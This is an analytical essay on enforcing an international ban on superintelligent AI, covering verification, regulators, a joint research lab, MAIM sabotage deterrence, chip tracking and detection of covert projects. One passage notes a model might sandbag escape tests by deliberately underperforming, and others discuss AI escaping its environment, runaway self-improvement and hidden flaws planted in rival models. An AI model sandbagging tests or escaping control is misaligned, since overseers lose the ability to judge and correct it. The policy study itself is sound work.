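Foreign governments can roughly estimate from a chip count how large a training run could be, but not what a model does. One data center with 10,000 H100s might run copies of a model that answer customers' questions, while another of the same size runs copies of the same model that write and test the training code for a successor. The plan prohibits only the second use, but the two buildings look alike in a satellite image and may draw about the same amount of power.

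| Restriction | What an accuser would have to show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| No AI that improves other AI | A model is helping to design or train another | Activity logs, code, researchers' testimony |
| No AI that can escape its environment | A model has the ability, even if it has never used it | Tests on the model itself |
| No unbounded AI | The developer cannot predict or limit what the model does | The safety case and internal test results |
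| No large model without a license | A training run passed the limit without permission | Chip counts, power use, the license register |

Only the last restriction leaves much evidence that outsiders can gather without entering the site. To check the others, a government would need an inspection, an informant or a successful hack. Scher also lists telling benign AI from dangerous AI as a challenge for verification. MIRI partly avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorized run above the limit is an attempt at superintelligence.

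Access to the model might not settle the matter either. An ability is harder to prove than an act, and a model that fails an escape test may be unable to escape or may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Two governments could disagree in good faith about the same results. A defector could exploit this by admitting inspectors and then disputing the tests while its project continued.

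Rules about size also have gaps. A lab could train several models below the threshold and merge them into a more capable one. It could also get better results from a small model by giving it more computing time for each answer. Inspectors who only added up training compute would miss both. The two kinds of rule work best together, because inspectors can use size to decide where to look and behavior to judge whether what they find is dangerous. A treaty that relied on behavior would still need much stronger rights of access than one that relied on size.

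### National regulators

Most of the detailed penalties apply to companies and the people who work for them. Each country would have a regulator adequately independent of political decision-making. It could shut down a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a license, remove a team and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

Cloud companies would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut down a model. In an emergency, the authorities could call on the cloud provider or the developer to do so. One reader of the plan worried that a company facing a large loss would hesitate, and suggested giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue if it used the switch needlessly. Controls built into the chips, which the plan also discusses, might eventually serve the same purpose.

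A determined government can already act quickly against a company on its own territory. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Miotti writes that this forced Anthropic to disable them. The Phase 0 powers would therefore work well against a private project if the host government wanted to stop it, but they would do little if that government were itself the defector, because the regulator would have to act against its own state.

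### GUARD and the other international bodies

The international bodies of Phase 1 are meant to deal with that case. An International AI Safety Commission would oversee the common rules, and an International AI Tribunal would hear disputes about them. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint research project of the member countries.

Miotti had proposed a joint laboratory before. In *Taking control* (2023), he recommended a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in which countries would jointly govern research on reducing the risks of advanced AI and on using it safely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would also have maintained a kill switch to halt development or withdraw a model in an emergency, and a worldwide cap on compute would have limited everyone else. *Multinational AGI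 Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a version that would be the world's only advanced AI facility, with a moratorium on such work everywhere else. A month later, Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A joint laboratory could discourage defection by giving members something to lose and by reassuring each of them that the others' best researchers were not working on a secret project. In the earlier arithmetic, holding back was worth nothing, and a state that saw a 2% chance of losing control and a 50% chance of being stopped valued defection at 14. Suppose that membership in GUARD is worth B to this state. If it lost its membership as soon as it defected, any B above 14 would deter it. But a covert defector would keep its membership unless it was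 caught, which happens half the time in this example. Its expected value from cheating would be 14 + 0.5B, so B would have to exceed 28, because inducements, like penalties, must be larger when detection is poor.

A joint laboratory like GUARD would also create risks. Scientists from every member country would learn methods they could take home, so a state might join and then leave with a shorter breakout time. The host country could seize the laboratory's chips and model weights. The commission would have to watch GUARD at least as closely as any national project, because GUARD would have the talent and hardware that a banned project needs.

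The tribunal would struggle to act in time, because international courts often take years to reach a judgment and a large training run takes weeks or months. Unless judges could order a project to stop while they considered the case, they would usually rule after the danger had passed or become irreversible. The tribunal would be more useful in less urgent disputes, such as whether a regulator had treated a foreign company fairly or whether the commission had set a threshold too low. Settling these disputes fairly would give states one less reason to leave the treaty.

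### What critics found in 2025

In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety organization, and ControlAI held a short red-teaming competition, in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed all six policies of Phase 0. Giftson found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, an unfair licensing system and no planning for extreme surprises. Giftson also argued that states needed more incentives to sign the treaty, and a reviewer agreed with this point for Phase 0.

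Giftson wanted oversight to begin with chip manufacturing, and proposed a moratorium on general AI systems until researchers had better tools for analyzing them. Even with these measures, Giftson did not think anyone could guarantee 20 years without ASI. Sprint entries are written quickly and prove little by themselves, but the criticism about incentives is hard to dismiss. A country that signed in Phase 0 would accept burdensome limits immediately, while many of the benefits, including a place in GUARD, would come later.

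Another participant considered how the plan would work in China and found problems at four levels, starting with the regulator. Chinese agencies work under the Communist Party, and political priorities can override their rules, so an independent regulator is unlikely. The regulator might let a favored lab underreport a training run, then overlook a doubtful test, and eventually protect a project it was supposed to stop.

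Local governments are a second problem, because officials who benefit from growth and investment may shield a successful lab from Beijing as well as from foreigners. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

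The third problem is the labs, which compete fiercely and often have weak internal oversight. A lab could buy chips on the gray market or split a large training run into pieces below the threshold. The participant acknowledged that companies anywhere might try this, but thought parts of it were more likely in China.

The fourth problem is that a national government's own interests may lead it to leave the treaty or never join. In 2025 China still struggled to make the most advanced chips at scale, so it had reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. As it becomes self-sufficient, it has less to lose by leaving. The United States, which already leads, may see little reason to join. If either country began to support a lab that skirted the rules, the other would probably follow, and the treaty would collapse.

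These levels call for different responses, but foreign intelligence services might find them hard to tell apart. Suppose satellites reveal an undeclared data center in a Chinese province. If local officials have hidden it from Beijing, a quiet warning could be enough, because the central government would have its own reasons to close the site. If Beijing ordered the project, the same warning would give it time to move the chips. The pollution case suggests that the central government can enforce a rule once it makes that rule a priority, so the hardest question is whether China's leaders would want the ban to work.

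The participant's proposed remedies follow the same reasoning. China's civil nuclear regulators are not independent of the Party either, yet they work with IAEA inspectors in a system that most observers consider successful. A treaty could therefore require competence and verifiability instead of independence. An international body could offer local authorities equipment and training, which would help them and let outsiders see what they were doing. Party committees inside technology companies could watch for violations if the leadership told them to.

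The participant suggested keeping the national government in through trade restrictions on states that defect or stay out, and through rewards for members, such as prominent roles in GUARD, access to advanced chips with built-in controls, and exclusive use of the best safety-tested models. Members could also agree in advance to share the profits from any safe and highly valuable AI. Bilge and Kasten commented on drafts of this analysis. Its author warned against concluding that China could never comply, and thought the United States and its leading labs might currently be the larger obstacle.

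A more optimistic answer to the criticism about incentives is that states would need few rewards if they took the danger seriously. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), supporting a moratorium becomes a purely self-interested state's best choice once the harm from losing control is high enough relative to the other factors. The paper argues that such a moratorium is becoming more likely because AI risk has moved from the fringe to the political mainstream in under three years. It cites, among other examples, the safety institute that Britain founded in November 2023 and the network of such institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in May 2024.

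The model is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, but the political evidence is weaker because a government can fund safety tests without believing that superintelligence would destroy it. Britain, which founded one of the first safety institutes, has declined to support a ban.

### Miotti on enforcement in 2026

Miotti described enforcement in simpler terms in June 2026. He proposed that the United States first prohibit superintelligence at home, then make it national policy to prevent its development everywhere, and build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Each member would prevent superintelligence from being built on its territory. The only measures he lists against non-members are the export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation mentioned earlier. He says members could use these measures but does not say they would have to. Unlike Yudkowsky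 and Soares, he does not mention military force.

These measures depend on finding the project early, but Miotti warns that monitoring could soon become impossible, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hold the technology back for 20 years. He adds that terrorists and other non-state groups might eventually be able to build superintelligence. If he is right, governments would have to slow progress in chips and algorithms as well as watch large data centers, or defectors would become undetectable long before the 20 years were up. Miotti sees the limited time for monitoring as a reason to start soon. On September 23, 2026, the day after Trump rejected global control of AI at the United Nations, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

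Miotti replies to those who consider an agreement unrealistic that people were just as pessimistic about nuclear nonproliferation, yet no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But a ban on superintelligence has to stop anyone from building it, not just from using it, and nonproliferation has failed by that standard four times. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after joining.

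## Deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

The draft treaties and *A Narrow Path* all require governments to sign on before anyone can enforce a ban. Some strategists think the major powers could restrain one another without a formal agreement, because each could wreck a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

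"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states have both a strong motive to stop a rival's superintelligence project and the means to do it. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. Other governments could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. A government that bids for dominance in AI therefore has to assume that someone will disable its project before it is finished. According to the paper, this already describes relations between the superpowers, and it can restrain them as soon as they recognize it, without long negotiations.

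MAIM is less ambitious than a ban because it lets states keep developing AI as long as no rival feels its survival is threatened. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they hope it will hold off the most destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. MAIM would still matter to supporters of a ban, since threats of sabotage may be their only option if there is no treaty or a powerful state stays out of one.

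The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

### The ladder and its upkeep

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with espionage, which shows a state how far its rivals have come. The next step is sabotage that spoils a training run or damages equipment without revealing who did it. Overt cyberattacks follow, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Moving up step by step gives the other side chances to back down and shows the attacker whether a milder measure is enough.

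*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments maintain this arrangement by discussing which projects they would find intolerable, keeping their espionage and sabotage capabilities ready, and building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Over time, states could add verification, such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

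They also advise governments not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a breakout. This would mean deliberately leaving some of their most valuable computers exposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles, is a precedent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state ignored this advice and built a fortified site, the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. They add that rivals could sabotage it during the long construction and could threaten other assets before it went online.

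The threat of sabotage can deter a government only if rivals can see its project and it knows roughly what would provoke them. The sabotage must work in time, and the government must believe that it will come. The government must also be better off holding back than going ahead with the project. David Abecassis of MIRI, writing in a personal capacity in *Refining MAIM* (2025), tests the proposal against a similar list of seven conditions drawn from research on deterrence. He thinks the proposal describes the problem correctly but doubts that its solution would be effective or stable.

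### Seeing a rival's project

Jason Ross Arnold thinks observation is the weakest part of the plan. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he grants that intelligence agencies should watch chips, data centers and total compute, but warns that they may still miss a better algorithm, a new model architecture or a way to learn from less data, any of which could matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

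Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, the analysts miss a real breakthrough, and nobody acts until it is too late. A leading state would also have good reason to spread false information that made it look further behind. Because spying on a project can yield the secrets needed to copy it, each side may treat the other's monitoring as theft.

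Arnold expects monitoring to be easier for China than for the United States at present, because American labs have poor security and work in an open society. Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate, although the models they release openly reveal something about their progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war but say the same is true of any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would be just as frightened and would have no shared escalation ladder to guide them. MIRI's team adds in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states could make the standoff more stable by increasing both visibility and the capacity for sabotage.

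That is a fair answer to someone who would otherwise choose an unrestrained race, but a weaker one to someone who would prefer a treaty with inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could itself force a rival to accept inspection, but Abecassis finds this circular. A state would need inspections to know when its threat applied, and it would need a working threat to get the inspections. It could instead threaten something easier to observe, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, but governments tend to resist that kind of blackmail.

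### Agreeing on what is forbidden

The main example of a red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is fully automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". The paper considers this the most plausible route to a sudden lead and also a likely way to lose control. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent the same runaway process.

Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A state could switch its models from permitted to forbidden work very quickly, or approach the line in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages of such a cycle are arguably visible in the AI engineering that AI agents now do, yet no government has publicly named that work as grounds for sabotage.

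Analysts disagree about how much time a recursion would leave for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence, while Arnold worries about a takeoff that lasts days or less. Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, doubts that there will be any decisive moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects a thousand small advances that arrive unevenly in different fields and take years to produce real power. If he is right, rivals have less to fear from one another but would never get a clear signal to act.

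In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line does not have to be precise to deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no one has taken down the US power grid. They add that states can clarify a vague line through regular talks or, in the worst case, through an initial, mild act of sabotage.

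Their example shows that ambiguity can deter, but everyone recognizes destroying a power grid as hostile, whereas companies train AI models every day. A vague threat against some of that training would leave even a cautious government unsure what to avoid, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as poorly defined as "AGI" would be useless. Abecassis would set the threshold earlier, at something outsiders can count, such as the number of advanced chips made or gathered in data centers. This threshold would resemble the limits in the draft treaties and, like them, would delay some of AI's benefits.

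### Stuxnet and the limits of sabotage

The best-known case of sabotage short of open war is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and came to light in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Abecassis writes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, which is about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines then installed.

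Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. In 2010 it also began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, much closer to weapons grade. By late 2013 it had about twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for disrupting the websites of US banks and for a 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

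Stuxnet at most delayed Iran's uranium enrichment and did not persuade Iran to give it up. It is weaker evidence of whether threatening sabotage would deter a state, because its makers wanted to break machines in secret and gave Iran no warning to heed.

A data center operator could recover from some attacks faster than Iran did. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and watch its performance closely. Abecassis notes that if someone corrupted the run, the developers could return to the last good copy. If they saved a copy every day and noticed the damage after three days, they would lose about three days of work. Copies would help less if the damage stayed hidden, because those saved after the attack would contain it too.

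Backups cannot restore destroyed chips, but an attacker would have to destroy a large share of them to cause a long delay. If an attack destroyed 11% of a project's chips at the start of a 100-day training run, and the run slowed in proportion, it would take 112 days. Adding six months would require destroying about 64% of the chips, assuming the owner found no replacements in the meantime.

Replacement chips may well be harder to get than replacement centrifuges were for Iran, which built its own. Few countries can make advanced chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could block the supply chain for months or years. They also point out that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the race. Abecassis doubts a cyberattack could reach enough of the hardware. The chips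 may differ in design and belong to different organizations, and an operator who noticed the attack could cut the power.

He has also seen tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other. Both projects slowed down but kept going. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and a game can show only what its players think is plausible.

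An attacker may be able to make a project less useful without destroying it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have done so. The US government might then hesitate to trust those models with military tasks, and could lose the strategic advantage even if training finished on time. But either tactic would do little to reduce the risk of a superintelligence escaping everyone's control.

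Cyberattacks may also become less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

### Believing the threat

A threat to sabotage a great power also invites a threat in return. Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people see training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as unthinkable. Governments would have to reverse that view before such threats seemed serious.

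Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised similar doubts in a 2025 reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mazarr, who has since repeated them, thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state could also prevent an attack by winning the race first, which gives it a reason to hurry. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

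Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so the lower steps of the ladder would not require a major policy change. Each step would make the next more believable. They also expect attitudes to shift, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

They also reject the complaint that victims may not know who attacked them, arguing that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. That holds for a government that already expects sabotage, but a developer who mistakes a sabotaged training run for a software fault will fix it and carry on. If an early act of sabotage is supposed to show where the red line is, the victim has to understand that it was deliberate.

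### Making restraint worthwhile

A state could believe every threat of sabotage and still go ahead with its project, because having the project stopped may leave it no worse off than never starting. A 2025 RAND publication raised this objection. If a state would lose only its AI program to sabotage, it would lose about as much by halting the program voluntarily.

In the earlier arithmetic, a state that saw a 2% chance of losing control valued an unstopped project at 78. If sabotage had a 90% chance of ending the project but brought no further penalty, an attempt would still be worth 7.8, so the state would hold back only if the attempt itself cost more than that. If the attempt cost 10 whether or not it succeeded, the chance of being stopped would have to exceed 87% to deter the state.

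Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to shift from denial, which makes an attempt fail, toward punishment, which makes the state regret the attempt. Denial is usually less dangerous. But if sabotage only delays a project, the attacker may have to threaten things the other government values more, which raises the risk of war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the incentives in a nuclear standoff and an AI race with a formal model. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

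V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war, and I is a fixed cost of acting. Take π = 0.9 and I = 10. If D grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the prize needed to justify a strike grows from about 122 to about 1,122. A more terrible war makes both sides more patient, because waiting is safe.

In the model's AI race, even an enormous expected disaster (D) gives a state no reason to slow down, because its rival may cause a catastrophe anyway, so waiting does not make one any less likely. MAIM could change this by letting a state that waits stop a rival that does not. Waiting would then be safer, but only for a government confident that its sabotage would work.

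Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would divert money from research to defenses, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking other states. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its project instead, other states would at least know what they faced.

### Odds and alternatives

Delaney estimates probabilities for a case in which the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it took such action, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

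Delaney's 25% result is better understood as the chance that sabotage leads the United States to back down. He reads it as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, but by his definition that delay happens at the second step, and the first two numbers alone give 42%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that MAIM is plausible but not certain to work. Delaney adds that whether the standoff then lasts depends heavily on verification.

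RAND researchers propose nearly the opposite approach. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs. Meanwhile, the United States would keep up in AI, improve its intelligence gathering, and harden and disperse its AI infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor a more resilient AI ecosystem in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say they are not trying to restrict the pace of AI.

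This might make war less likely, but it would also make a ban harder to enforce. Data centers that can survive an attack by China can also survive one by a coalition enforcing a treaty. If both superpowers followed RAND's advice and one of them later broke a ban, other countries would have fewer ways to stop it short of major war.

### What a treaty would add

A treaty could supply much of what MAIM lacks. The draft treaties replace a vague red line with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and they give inspectors access that states would otherwise have to gain by spying. Their parties also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, whereas a state sabotaged under MAIM has made no such promise.

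Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, write that its simplest forms need no new treaty, but they concede that its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They see deterrence as a route to an agreement. Rivals have little reason to open their data centers to one another today, and the fear of sabotage could give them a reason. They also doubt that wary states would agree to halt development unless those states could detect and stop violations.

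A treaty also has drawbacks. It takes time to negotiate, and a state could race ahead during the talks, whereas MAIM needs only the capabilities that governments already have. A treaty can also create false confidence. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true size only from defectors. A government that trusted a ban on superintelligence too much might neglect its own intelligence work and be unprepared for a violation.

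The draft treaties guard against this by protecting national technical means and letting a party act on its own.

### A compute organization with many off-switches

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence, circulated in 2026, would build MAIM into an international institution. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier computing capacity in a few monitored facilities, develop advanced AI there, and oversee how members used it. A large enough minority of members could force a pause in development, even if the organization objected.

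The organization would punish violations by cutting off access, first to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and in the gravest cases to computing power. Separately, member states would share remote off-switches for the computing facilities. About 30% of members acting together could activate the switches, although the proposal allows for a higher threshold. As a last resort, a state could attack a facility on its own, and the facilities would be in remote places to limit the harm.

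This design addresses several objections to MAIM. Members would see most of what the machines were doing and could stop them without hacking or bombing anything. No great power would have a veto. In return for holding back, a state would share in the AI that the organization developed.

Because the threshold is low, six members of a 20-member organization could shut down computers on which the other 14 depended, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel. The host of a facility could also try to disable the switches before anyone voted. This arrangement would not be a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense, because the organization would itself be working on more capable AI. Like GUARD, it would need close monitoring.

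Under the proposal, France, Britain and the European Union would begin, with a small coalition if necessary. They would announce deliberately ambiguous thresholds for intervention and escalate from market restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage if other states refused to cooperate, with missile strikes as the last resort. Its author thinks France is unlikely to do this before AI automates much of AI research, and is not certain the approach would do more good than harm.

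The model for the organization is the European Coal and Steel Community, which went from a French declaration in May 1950 to working institutions in the summer of 1952. But its six founders were all on the same side of the Cold War. A compute organization would have to include the United States and China and ask them to hand over the technology in which they compete most fiercely.

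## Finding and inspecting a hidden project

Treaties and threats of sabotage both depend on detecting a banned project in time to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into three tasks: keeping new chips away from undeclared sites, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that declared chips do nothing forbidden. They think governments could manage the first and third today, if necessary by halting chip production or cutting the power to a declared site. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because it gets harder as dangerous AI needs less compute.

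### Chip records

Sales records are a natural place to start because so few companies make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The owner is known more often than the location, and Epoch's catalog of large data centers accounts for only about 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a very loose one, since 1% of those chips would be enough for a 10,000-chip data center.

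Smuggled chips leave a large gap in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

Investigators have caught some of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy some 430 H100s at 2025 prices and a tiny part of Epoch's total. Nusca (2025) reported in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* that American officials had also tracked shipments of AI hardware to see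 whether they ended up in China.

If China joined a ban, it would have to declare its smuggled chips along with the rest. But a Chinese government that wanted to cheat would probably start with those chips, because they are the ones other countries have the worst records of.

### Satellite images and power use

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which its cooling equipment must remove. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. With 100, nothing visible from outside shows that the building contains the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection near 10,000 H100-equivalents.

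Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that one small study cannot show what intelligence agencies can do. The study also provides little evidence about deliberately hidden sites. They think outsiders could not rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

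Private analysts can do some of this work too. A specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases are enough to follow the construction of the largest data centers.

Electricity records help narrow the search because data centers draw a steady load day and night, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, and those near that size are also hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

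More efficient chips will make power use a weaker clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that rate continued for five years, the same computing capacity would need only about 12 megawatts, close to the limit of what satellites can detect. A state could benefit from this only if it obtained the newer chips without anyone tracking them.

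Power readings are more informative at a declared site. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter taking at least two readings a second can detect this rhythm at a site whose owner claims only to be running finished models. In the study's tests, most attempts to hide the training failed, and the others slowed the training or made it less efficient.

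### Intercepted messages and informants

Intercepted messages or a successful hack can reveal what a building is for, which a photograph rarely can. But both methods yield little against a careful project, and analysts have to recognize the important message among millions of ordinary ones. Automation has helped less than one might expect. A security engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* described years of attempts to flag unusual server or browser activity automatically, and said "we never really succeeded at that".

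Intelligence agencies could look for a hidden project by watching for AI researchers who leave their jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including methods for identifying covert projects. Tracking researchers works best when a project recruits well-known people. It would miss a team of little-known researchers, and it will miss more projects as AI takes over research that used to require a large staff.

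Someone inside the project may also reveal it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each insider had an independent 0.5% chance per year of informing a foreign government (an invented figure), the chance of exposure in the first year would be 39% for a project with 100 insiders and 92% for one with 500.

Real insiders can be much more reluctant to come forward. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program for about fifteen years before one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and revealed its scale to Western governments. The draft treaties offer whistleblowers asylum, but someone who fears for relatives at home may still stay silent.

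On-site inspectors can count chips, read logs, question staff and look for hidden rooms, so they can settle many questions that remote methods leave open. But they first need to know where to go, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining inspections with satellite and infrared images, which can point to suspicious sites. It warns that a well-hidden project with strong security would be hard to uncover even with these methods combined.

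### Estimates of detection

There is no track record for calculating the chance of finding a secret AI project, but nuclear inspection offers one benchmark. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), IAEA standards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The paper applies the same figure to undeclared enrichment, which seems optimistic because inspectors regularly measure declared material but may not know that an undeclared plant exists.

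Even a 90% chance of detection might not be enough to deter a defector. In the earlier arithmetic, a state that saw a 2% chance of losing control held back only if others had at least a 61% chance of stopping its project. If they found 90% of projects, they would still have to stop about two-thirds of those to reach 61%.

*Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026, gives a more direct estimate. Under the plan, the United States and China would slow AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates that if China began a capable effort to divert chips a year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence, even if the United States carried out its side of the plan competently. A commenter on the plan gives the median as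 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so large because the plan expects the world's stock of chips to grow enormously by then. The estimate covers only the diversion, and others might still discover the project later.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says inspectors would be expected to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes runaway AI improvement about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower and would take 18 years to make six months of progress. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

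These estimates assume that a small project stays short of compute. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates what happens if everyone's computing capacity keeps growing during a pause. In Gan's example, two rival countries stop improving their AI when one is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because its computing capacity doubles every six months. The leader has to find the project and respond within that time.

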